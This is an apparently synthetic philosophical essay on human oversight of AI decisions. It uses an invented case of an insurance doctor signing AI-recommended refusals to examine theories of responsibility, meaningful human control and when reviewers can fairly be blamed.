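# Human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions and what theories of responsibility say about it

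## What a human reviewer is for, and what it means to be responsible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person supervises an AI system in use and has the authority to change its outputs or their effects. Organisations use it where a wrong decision can do serious harm. For example, a radiologist checks a scan that software has already read, a judge weighs a risk score before deciding on parole, and staff at banks, insurers and public agencies confirm decisions that a program proposed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. Psychologists and engineers mostly study whether the supervising person catches the system's errors, while philosophers and lawyers ask whether that person becomes answerable for a decision by approving it.

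In an invented case, a health insurer buys a program that reads each request for treatment and recommends paying or refusing. Payments go out automatically, but a refusal takes effect only when one of the insurer's doctors signs it. On an ordinary day, one doctor signs 240 refusals in eight hours, which leaves two minutes for each. Her screen shows a summary of the patient's file, the program's recommendation and a box for her signature. She may open the full file, and she may override the program, meaning approve the treatment against its recommendation. In the AI Act's terms, the company that developed the program is its provider and the insurer is its deployer. The doctor is the reviewer, the person who examines a recommendation and accepts or changes it. Her signature is a sign-off, a named person's approval that puts a recommended decision into effect.

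### Where the person stands in the process

The insurer could have placed people at other points in the process. A supervisor could watch the program's output live and halt the system when refusals for one illness suddenly triple. An auditor could read a sample of last month's refusals, reverse the bad ones and have the provider adjust the program. A panel could hear patients who contest a refusal. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk from a 2025 research seminar in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gives a similar list of approval, monitoring, correction and examination after a complaint. She adds that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample, and may be routine or happen only when an affected person asks for it.

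One way to sort these positions is by whose judgement goes into the decision. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates first-degree overseers, who take part in making a decision, from second-degree overseers, who only correct it. His test for the first degree is counterfactual influence, meaning that the initial output could have been different because of that person. Doctors and judges who decide with the help of a prediction pass the test, while auditors and appeal bodies do not. At Meta, a content moderator whose judgement settles whether a post stays up is a first-degree overseer. The company's Oversight Board, which in 2022 restored a Facebook post that a partly automated system had removed, is a second-degree one. An engineer who sets the fraud score above which a card payment fails has also influenced every later rejection,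 and Laux would decide case by case whether such developers count as overseers. Someone at the provider likewise chose the score at which the insurer's program recommends refusal, and that choice shaped all 240 of the doctor's cases before she saw them.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, redefine the distinction between being "in the loop" and "on the loop" by whether the process can run without the person. Someone is in the loop when no decision can take effect without their contribution, and on the loop when decisions take effect by default but they can prevent or change them. An influential scale of automation places an approval requirement and a time-limited veto at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, but on this view the person's causal role differs in kind between them. Suppose the insurer rewrites its rule so that each refusal takes effect after two minutes unless the doctor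 objects. Her screen and workload stay the same, but if she is distracted, refusals now take effect instead of waiting for her approval.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. This excludes a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. One person can be both approver and overseer, but a doctor whose signature keeps the process moving may lack the critical distance she needs to judge it. Laux's earlier usage is wider and more convenient here. It counts a doctor with the authority to override as exercising oversight, whether she does it well or badly.

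People who serve as gates differ in how much they can affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference using computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. It models the AI system as a machine that pauses to consult a human, and examines how far the human's reply can alter the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the machine. In endpoint action, the machine presents one real choice and the person's answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, the two go back and forth with no preset limit. A driver whose route planner offers a single route, to take or ignore, is a trivial monitor, while a driver who picks among several routes performs an endpoint action. The insurer's doctor also performs an endpoint action, as long as she can approve the treatment instead of signing the refusal. If the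 insurer removed that option, so that she could only sign the refusal or leave it unsigned, she would lose most of her power while keeping the same job title. She would still be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but she would be a trivial monitor in this one.

### What the person is there to achieve

Writers on oversight claim several benefits for it and often mention them together. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat reducing risk as the goal and judge oversight's effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Laux records two other kinds of reasons: values such as dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and public trust in the technology. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make finer distinctions. They list corrective roles, which deal with error, bias and situations the system does not fit. They also list justificatory,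 dignitary and accountability roles, and "friction" roles, in which the person slows a process down. Much of this can be summarized as four hopes: fewer errors, respect for the person the decision affects, someone to answer for the decision, and legitimacy.

The insurer's arrangement does better on some of them than on others, and even the first is less simple than it looks. Suppose 12 of the day's 240 refusals are wrong. The doctor catches three of these but also overturns five correct refusals, which raises the number of errors from 12 to 14. Gaube and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since reviewers can introduce mistakes and biases of their own, but their measure also includes severity. A patient who goes without a necessary operation loses more than an insurer that pays for a treatment outside the policy, so the doctor's decisions may still have reduced harm.

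Oversight can show respect for the patient without improving accuracy, and vice versa. A doctor who spent half an hour on every file and then agreed with the program each time would not change the error rate, but a person would have considered each patient's case individually. An audit team that sampled refusals and had the provider repair the program might prevent many wrong refusals, but no person would have looked at most of the refusals that patients received.

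The signature gives the patient a name, but it is doubtful that someone who spent two minutes on a summary can explain the refusal. Legitimacy, if it means only public acceptance, is the easiest of the four benefits to obtain. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and he warns that this trust is misplaced if the oversight does not work. An insurer could win acceptance by stating in the refusal letter that a physician reviewed the case, even if the review took only two minutes. An insurer that says it has "human oversight" has therefore not specified which of these benefits it provides.

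### Senses of responsibility

Suppose one of the 240 files contained a surgeon's letter showing that the treatment was necessary, but the program left the letter out of its summary. The doctor signed, and the patient suffered lasting harm. People will say the doctor was responsible, but they may mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI under four headings: causal, role, legal and moral.

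Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The doctor's signature, the program's faulty summary and the insurer's daily workload all meet this test. Because so many things count as causes, the test can identify candidates for blame but can't determine which of them to blame. Someone can also cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

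Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The doctor's is to check refusals. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning such duties. A duty should be clear and suit its context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. "Check every refusal on its medical merits" is clear enough, but it may be impossible to do in two minutes a file, and a quota of 240 may conflict with the doctor's duties to patients. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that holding a role does not by itself make someone liable or open to moral sanction. They call it scapegoating to punish a role-holder who does not meet the other conditions.

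Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Moral responsibility concerns whether an act or outcome is properly the person's own, and whether praise or blame is appropriate. Moral responsibility usually requires a causal contribution, but legal responsibility may not. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's fault.

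Role duties are forward-looking, so the doctor has hers before anything has gone wrong. Blame and liability are backward-looking because they concern what she has already done. The two kinds of responsibility can interfere with each other. According to *Varieties of responsibility*, attributing backward-looking responsibility for a product's failures makes people less willing to learn from the defects and to take on forward-looking responsibility. If the insurer disciplined its doctors for every decision they wrongly signed, they might well stop reporting that the summaries leave out letters.

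Four narrower terms describe how the doctor could be responsible afterwards. Answerability means that others can justifiably demand a person's reasons for a decision. The patient can justifiably demand the doctor's reasons even if the refusal was correct, and a good answer may end the matter.

A person is blameworthy for a wrong when it is fitting to blame them for it. Blameworthiness requires more than answerability, and philosophers commonly tie it to a control condition (the person could have made a relevant difference) and a knowledge condition (the person knew, or should have known, what mattered). If the surgeon's letter had been missing from the full file as well, the doctor might still owe the patient an explanation but not deserve blame.

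The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal, a parliament or a journalist, and the consequences range from fines to public disgrace. Consequences need not follow in every case, but for Bovens they must be possible, or the actor is merely supplying information. A doctor who must explain her refusals to a medical board that can suspend her licence is accountable. If her signatures are only recorded in a log that anyone may inspect but nobody examines, the process is transparent but she is not accountable for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the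 first step of this relationship. The patient can have a claim to reasons without the other steps, though, since a doctor may owe an explanation that no forum can make her give.

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The provider may not have known how the insurer stored its letters. The insurer may have relied on its doctors, and the doctor on the summary. There is disagreement over whether such cases leave a real gap or only a fault that is hard to trace. Requiring a human in the loop is a common remedy, but the human's signature can hide the gap without closing it. Porter and colleagues describe how the nearest operator can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over or knowledge of.

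### From judging people to building processes

People usually apply theories of responsibility after the event, to decide whether someone deserves blame. But the conditions these theories set for blame can also be used in advance, to specify what a reviewer needs. If the doctor is blameworthy only when she could have known about the letter, then an insurer that wants her to be responsible for what she signs has to give her access to the letter and time to read it.

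Markus Langer and the philosopher Sarah Sterz go further in another of the talks that Langer and colleagues collect. They argue that effective oversight requires sufficient power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions, and that this is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, building a process to reduce harm and building it to make somebody responsible are the same task. But a conscientious doctor with an hour for each file and full authority could still overturn more correct refusals than wrong ones, and she would be responsible for every one of them. Van de Poel and Sand add that blameworthiness, accountability and forward-looking responsibility may each require a different type of control. An insurer that has equipped its doctor to explain her decisions may therefore not have equipped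 her to prevent bad ones.

The insurer could give the doctor more time, fuller files or a lower quota, or it could remove her authority to sign off and give the decision to someone else. How can it use an account of when people are responsible to choose among these options?

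## Philosophical argument: what a reviewer must control and know

The following argument connects the fairness of blaming a doctor afterwards with how the insurer should organise her work beforehand.

1. When a signed decision does wrongful harm, the institution and others will hold the signer responsible for it.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for a harm if they had no control over it or could not have known what mattered about it.
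3. An institution should not create a job in which it can expect to treat people unfairly.
4. Therefore, an institution must either give its signers control and knowledge or not assign them the responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) support premise 2 in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They warn that making people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard for courts to enforce. They also argue that because users ought to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, designers ought not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. On this view, both the provider and the insurer owe the doctor a way to find out that the summaries can leave out letters.

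Premise 1 is a prediction, and it would be false of an insurer that treated signatures as a formality and blamed whoever set the workload. But that insurer would already comply with the conclusion, because it has in effect chosen the second option. A critic might reject premise 3 on the grounds that a little unfairness is justified if fear of blame makes doctors more careful. Fear might make the doctor use her two minutes better, but it can't give her time to look for a letter that the summary omits.

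Premise 2 is the most disputed. Strict liability, which requires only a causal connection to the harm, is compatible with it if "responsible" means blameworthy. Free-will sceptics, who think that nobody is ever morally responsible, would agree that it is unfair to blame the hurried doctor. But they would say the same about a doctor with an hour for each file, so for them equipping her doesn't help and only the second option remains. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) raises a more troublesome objection. It argues that people who delegate a task to a machine can be responsible for harm that they neither controlled nor foresaw. The argument depends on what those people chose earlier, and it is easier to assess once the two conditions are clear.

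The conclusion also allows the insurer to have no responsible signer at all, but some institutions may not have that option. Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument against autonomous weapons. The laws of war require that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in war. Sparrow thought nobody could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon did the killing, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. If patients similarly had a right to a responsible decision-maker for every refusal, the insurer would have to equip its doctors or stop refusing treatment in this way.

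### Control that responds to reasons

Porter calls control and knowledge the "Aristotelian conditions" of responsibility. She connects the control condition to Aristotle's idea that a person controls an action when its origin lies in that person. The knowledge condition excuses people who did not know what they were doing, unless their ignorance was negligent. A doctor who never opens a file because reading bores her, for example, has no excuse.

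"Control" is ambiguous, however. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, the ability to do otherwise, from guidance control, which depends on how the person actually came to act. They argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. Suppose the "approve" button on the doctor's screen is broken, so the patient gets a refusal whichever button the doctor presses. Without knowing this, the doctor refuses a treatment because she dislikes the patient. She could not have prevented the refusal, but she made it freely and for her own reasons, so on their account she can still be responsible for it. But if the insurer wants her to stop wrong refusals, she must be able to change the outcome, even if a theory of blame does not require it.

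Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, must respond to reasons. In Veluwenkamp's summary, it must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. People under hypnosis fail this test. Someone with severe agoraphobia may also fail it when he sees a stranger outside who needs help but cannot make himself leave the house. He knows he ought to go, but this knowledge has too little effect on what he does.

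Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. She makes it her own by believing, on appropriate evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin, because he knows that the method is random.

Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to the process by which the insurer's doctor actually decides, not to her general ability to reason. She spends two minutes on a summary and a recommendation. If the program leaves a surgeon's letter out of the summary, she signs just as she would if the letter were not in the patient's file. The process does not respond to the letter, although she would if she saw it. Whether the process is her own depends on what she has reason to believe. If she knows that the summaries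 are unreliable and signs anyway, she resembles the man with the coin. If the provider has assured her that they are complete, she has misjudged the effects of her signature through no fault of her own.

### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were writing about individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by treating devices, software and organisations as parts of the mechanism through which people act. On their account, a system is under "meaningful human control" only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing, which correspond to the two parts of guidance control.

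Tracking requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this more precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most wolf photographs had snow. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

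The insurer's program might have a similar flaw. Suppose that in past years most requests on an old paper form were for excluded treatments, and the program learned to refuse requests on that form. Its record would look good until a patient with a valid claim used the old form. An auditor who only counted correct refusals would miss the problem. To find it, she would have to change the form while keeping the medical facts fixed, then change the facts while keeping the form fixed. The doctor could supply the responsiveness that the program lacks. In Porter's medical example, an experienced clinician would probably ignore an anomalous test result caused by a sampling error, while an automated system might raise the patient's medication because of it.

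The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system should follow. They may be those of designers or legislators, so a system can satisfy the condition without always following its operator's wishes. It can also satisfy the condition while serving bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, and that the commander is culpable. By the same reasoning, an insurer that deliberately built a program to refuse expensive treatments would have that program under control, but this control would not protect patients.

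Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without ill will. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the insurer, an engineer might know that the program cannot read scanned letters but assume that the doctors open the files. The doctor might know that she will have to answer for her signature but think the summaries are complete. Neither of them would then meet both requirements.

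*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) treats tracing as a matter of degree and describes a table for scoring it. Assessors rate each person on a six-point scale for four things: exerting operational control, being involved, understanding the system, and understanding their own moral responsibility for it. They keep the highest score anyone achieved on each item, and the lowest of these four is the final score.

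This procedure goes wrong in the case just described. Suppose the doctor scores 5 on everything except understanding the system, where she scores 2, and the engineer scores 5 on understanding the system and no more than 2 on anything else. The highest score on every item is 5, so the final score is also 5, although neither person has both the understanding and the responsibility. A better procedure would find each person's lowest score and keep the highest of those, giving a result of 2, which fits the original condition.

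### Which reasons matter

Judging whether a system tracks the relevant reasons requires knowing what those reasons are. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering them by how close they are to the behaviour in question. For example, a car turns right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, which is a near reason. The driver's more distant reasons might include getting home and being rested for work the next day. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a simple priority rule that they suggest for automated cars, under which the car should act on a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a driver called Lucy takes manual control because she feels like driving, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back, because her safety is the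 more distant reason.

The doctor's nearest reason for signing may be to clear one file before the next one arrives. A more distant reason is that patients should get the treatment their policies cover, which is presumably why she took up medicine and why the insurer employs a doctor for the task. With a quota of 240, she usually acts on the nearer reason. Under the priority rule, she should act on the more distant one whenever the two conflict, so the insurer would have to let her put a doubtful file aside without falling behind.

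Veluwenkamp objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's examples are intentions and plans, which are not reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because theories of responsibility do. A drug addict or a person under hypnosis still acts on beliefs and desires, so if responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, those theories could not explain why such people lack it. They lack it because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have for acting differently.

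The insurer should therefore look for a review process that can respond to the reasons for or against a treatment, whether or not the doctor knows of them. The surgeon's letter is a reason to approve the treatment even if the doctor hasn't read it, so a process that cannot respond to the letter fails the condition. It fails even if it tracks the doctor's motivating reasons by perfectly serving her intention to finish by five o'clock.

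Veluwenkamp's argument also casts doubt on using tracking to identify who is responsible. Some supporters of meaningful human control use it this way, arguing that if a car responds to its driver's intentions, the driver is responsible for what it does. But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, the patient's need for treatment is equally a reason for the doctor, the insurer and the provider. We therefore can't identify which of them is responsible from the fact that a process responds to that need. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to judge how the system behaves. This also better describes the commander who orders an unlawful attack. His weapon fails the tracking condition because it responds to his intentions and not to the strongest normative reasons, but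 the attack can still be traced to him.

Kozlovski doubts that a system should always ignore motives that good reasons don't support. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. He has good reason not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason, in which case the car ought to drive him there. That reply seems right, but it means a designer has to decide how much weight to give such rights before judging whether the system tracks the reasons correctly.

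Kozlovski's main point is harder to answer. Sometimes reasons do not settle a choice, because neither option is better and the two are not exactly equal either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Some requests for treatment may be like this, where the treatment has a modest chance of benefit but serious side effects. The knowledge condition cannot then require the doctor to know the correct answer, since there is none, but it can require her to know that reasons do not settle the case. She could not tell this from a bare recommendation to refuse.

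### Four conditions for the reviewer

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether anyone in the system has the right kind of control, but for sign-off the insurer needs to know whether this particular doctor has it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address that question in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that the first three are together equivalent to moral responsibility. This longer argument is the source of the view Langer and Sterz defended in their talk, that effective oversight is equivalent to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

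Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. The doctor can override the program, so she has causal power over each refusal as long as her overrides take effect. If a manager routinely reversed them, her override would be a pseudo-option. If each override required a report that took twenty minutes to write, it would still be a real option, though an unattractive one, because the report would take up the time she needs for ten other files. Her power is also limited to individual cases, since she can approve one patient's treatment but can't repair the program that produces the summaries. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, for a tool that ranks university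 applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard an output and report problems to the provider. The doctor would need a similar way to report problems with her program.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one decides. The overseer should understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what will happen if she does. This is the condition that the insurer's arrangement most clearly fails. Suppose it takes ten minutes to read a full file. In an eight-hour day, the doctor can read at most 48 files. She signs 240 refusals, so she signs at least 192 of them, or four in five, without having read the file. If she must read the file to know what matters about the refusal, at least those 192 signatures fail the knowledge condition. If she instead spends two minutes on each file, all 240 may fail it. Reading every file would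 take 40 hours, so the insurer would need five doctors.

One objection is that the doctor does not need the full file for every case. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer can be ignorant of some things as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives, and they suggest that a tool could select the outputs that need review. Suppose 200 of the refusals concern treatments that the policy plainly excludes, and someone can tell this from the request alone. The doctor could then read the other 40 files in full and have eighty minutes left over. This would be an improvement only if the sorting did not depend on the summaries. A file whose decisive letter is missing from the summary looks like an easy case, so a doctor who used the summaries to choose which files to open would tend to skip the ones she most needed to see.

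The doctor had time to read any single file, including the one with the surgeon's letter, but it doesn't follow that she had time to read them all, and nothing marked that file out from the rest. A lawyer for the insurer might still object that she could have known about the letter, since she could have opened the file. But the knowledge condition concerns what she should have known, and she can hardly be faulted for spending her 48 readings on other patients. The lawyer would have a much better case if the summary had included the words "surgical correspondence attached".

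The third condition, self-control, means that the doctor can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who lacks self-control because supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is too dull for anyone to stay focused. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. The doctor may meet the condition at nine in the morning but no longer meet it by four in the afternoon, especially if the program is usually right and she slips into automation bias, following its recommendations instead of checking them. The insurer could shorten her sessions or give her more varied work, since telling her to concentrate won't fix the problem.

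The doctor has fitting intentions if she means to reduce the risk of wrong decisions while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues' clearest case of failure is a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides the system when it ranks applicants of colour highly. Ordinary conflicts between roles can also produce unfitting intentions, as when a hiring manager must both guard against unfairness and invite only the candidates who look strongest. The doctor's intentions are probably good. They would be harder to maintain if her bonus depended on how much the insurer saved, or if she had to justify every override in writing but never a refusal.

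Sterz and colleagues could use these definitions to answer the case of the conscientious doctor who has an hour for each file and still overturns more correct refusals than wrong ones. They could say that she does not know which action reduces the risk, so she lacks epistemic access and is neither effective nor, in that respect, responsible. This reply still equates effectiveness with responsibility, but it excuses her too easily if her ignorance is her own fault.

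### Responsibility through an earlier choice

Suppose the doctor has done this work before and knows that a proper review takes ten minutes. The insurer tells her about the 240 refusals a day and asks whether she can manage. She says yes because she wants the salary. Once she starts, she regrets saying yes and does her best with every file, but she signs the refusal that overlooks the surgeon's letter. When she signs, she has causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, but she lacks epistemic access, so her oversight is ineffective.

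Sterz and colleagues hold people responsible for a past event only if they met the same three conditions in the relevant respect, so by their definition the doctor is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm. Yet she seems responsible in the way that a drunk driver is. A driver who is too drunk to control his car or notice a child in the road has no excuse, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing as well, because responsibility for the later harm traces back to a time when the person did meet the conditions. Porter's version of the principle is that loss of control or ignorance cannot excuse people who are responsible for it. She notes that they may either cause the loss or go ahead in spite of it, and that the drunk driver does both. The doctor did not create the quota, but she went ahead knowing what it would do.

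If responsibility of this kind counts, the equation is false, because the doctor is responsible and has fitting intentions but is not effective. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she is responsible for knowingly accepting the job, and that their equation concerns only the responsibility a reviewer has while she reviews. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the insurer cannot conclude that a doctor was able to protect anyone just because she deserves blame. Asking her to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for 240 refusals a day might make her more blameworthy, but it would not prevent any wrong refusals.

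Tracing also has limits that protect the doctor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before he flies, he ought to check, or have someone check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he should. If he neglects this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, he may be responsible because of the earlier failure. However, he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if his check could not have revealed the fault, responsibility may trace back to them instead. Similarly, a driver is not to blame for a crash if someone has tampered with his brakes.

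The doctor's responsibility therefore depends on what happened beforehand. She is less responsible, and her managers more so, if the insurer told her that the summaries were complete. The same is true if it doubled her quota after she had moved cities for the job and threatened to dismiss her if she objected. If the insurer disciplined her anyway, she would be in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little power to control, though she might still be answerable to the patient.

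Porter departs from premise 2 by applying tracing to the decision to use a machine at all. She argues that people who hand a decision to an autonomous system are open to moral appraisal for the harm it causes, even if they could not control or foresee that harm when it happened. They are blameworthy if they were negligent. They may also be blameworthy if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and their purpose did not justify imposing that risk on others. She assigns responsibility both to those who deploy the system and to those who design and approve it.

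Premise 2 is therefore too strong for someone who makes such a decision, unless it allows control and knowledge to come before the harm. This change does not help the insurer blame its doctor. She did not design the program or decide to use it, and with two minutes a file she had little choice but to rely on its summaries. The managers decided to use it, and they could have worked out before the first refusal went out that one doctor can read only 48 files a day. A doctor who had ample time but relied on the summaries to save effort would be in a different position, because she would have delegated the reading herself.

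## Philosophical argument: giving reasons for a decision one has signed

A patient whose insurer refused to cover his treatment may want to know why before he wants to blame anyone, whether or not the law entitles him to an explanation. Some philosophers treat this demand for reasons as the core of responsibility. They hold that a person is responsible for something if others can sensibly ask her to justify it.

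### What counts as an answer

T. M. Scanlon begins with attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, that depend on what a person takes to be a good reason. Hunger is different, since people get hungry whether or not they see any reason to. Someone who intends to refuse a request will normally drop the intention if she discovers that her reasons were bad, so it makes sense to ask her what they are. For Scanlon, the doctor is responsible for a refusal because it reflects her judgement that something counts in favour of refusing.

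Angela Smith applies this idea to things people never chose, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday (*Responsibility for Attitudes*, 2005). Forgetting can show that the friend mattered less than she should have, and the friend can fairly ask about it. If the doctor overlooks a surgeon's warning in the summary because she has stopped thinking of refusals as important, Smith would hold her answerable. But if the program left the warning out, the doctor's failure to notice it doesn't show what she cares about.

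Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, adds that answering for a decision means explaining what good one saw in it, rather than listing causes or reporting events as an eyewitness would. If the doctor tells the patient only that the program recommended refusal and that she signed, she has said nothing that a bystander could not have told him.

David Shoemaker thinks answerability is one of three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgement, and the fitting responses are regret and pride. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. Unlike Bovens's accountability, Shoemaker's does not require a forum. When someone has done wrong, accountability in Shoemaker's sense amounts to blameworthiness.

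If the doctor signed a wrong refusal, Shoemaker would ask whether her signature expressed a lasting trait such as laziness, what reasons she saw for refusing, and how seriously she took the patient's interests. The answers can differ, as when a doctor spends an anxious hour on a file and then misreads a clinical guideline. She has judged badly but has not disregarded the patient. She should explain herself and may regret the decision, but the patient's anger would be misplaced. Smith rejects Shoemaker's division because she thinks blaming someone is a way of asking for a justification. On either view, the patient is asking for the doctor's reasons, and a doctor who only copied a recommendation may have none.

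### Access to the program's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a reviewer often cannot be responsible for following a recommendation unless she can find out why the system made it. By "responsible" they mean blameworthy, though they add that explanations also help a person answer for her decision. Their argument relies on a precise version of the knowledge condition. Any action can be described in many ways, and a person is responsible for it under a particular description only if she was in a position to know that the description applied.

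In one example, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection. An explanation could change this even if the system never used race directly. If it showed that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted against her, Herbert might recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then check how the system had rated similar applicants from elsewhere.

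Herbert is in a worse position when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three because of her grades from Yale, her foreign language and her work abroad. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary either way. He could not even harm the company on purpose, since he doesn't know whether excluding April would harm it.

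Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained recommendations create a dilemma. A recommendation is pointless if it matches the decision Herbert would have made anyway. If it differs from that decision and his own reasons are not conclusive, it undermines his responsibility.

### When a good track record is enough

The insurer might reply that the doctor does not need the program's reasons if she knows how often it is right. Suppose the program's recommendation is right in 90 of 100 files, the doctor's own judgement is right in 80, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right in 72 files, only the program in 18, only the doctor in 8, and neither in 2.

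These numbers count against both halves of the dilemma. The doctor and the program agree on 74 files and are right in 72 of them, or 97 per cent, so agreement gives the doctor good reason to be more confident. They disagree on 26 files, and the program is right in 18 of them, so following it in those cases is a sensible bet rather than an arbitrary choice.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines a strong form of this reply, which he calls AI preemptionism. It holds that when a system is reliably better than its user, the user should replace her own reasons with its output instead of weighing the two together. Its supporters argue that partial deference is less accurate than full deference. In the example, a doctor who always follows the program is right 90 times, one who always trusts herself is right 80 times, and one who tosses a coin whenever she and the program disagree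 is right 85 times.

Lange rejects preemptionism. A system may not have considered everything that its user knows, yet its success encourages her to assume that it has. It also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn her of a mistake. And if a doctor abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output, she ends up with a conclusion that she does not understand. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one reason among others. They should defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

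- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last situation matters most for the doctor. Suppose that in six of the eight files where only she was right, and in no other disagreement, she had read a letter that the program had not. If she overrode the program in just those six files, she would be right 96 times, more often than if she always deferred. But to do this she must know which documents the program read. Lange's defence of deference therefore supports a modest version of what Baum and colleagues want. The doctor needs a list of the program's inputs, even if she does not need an account of how it weighed them.

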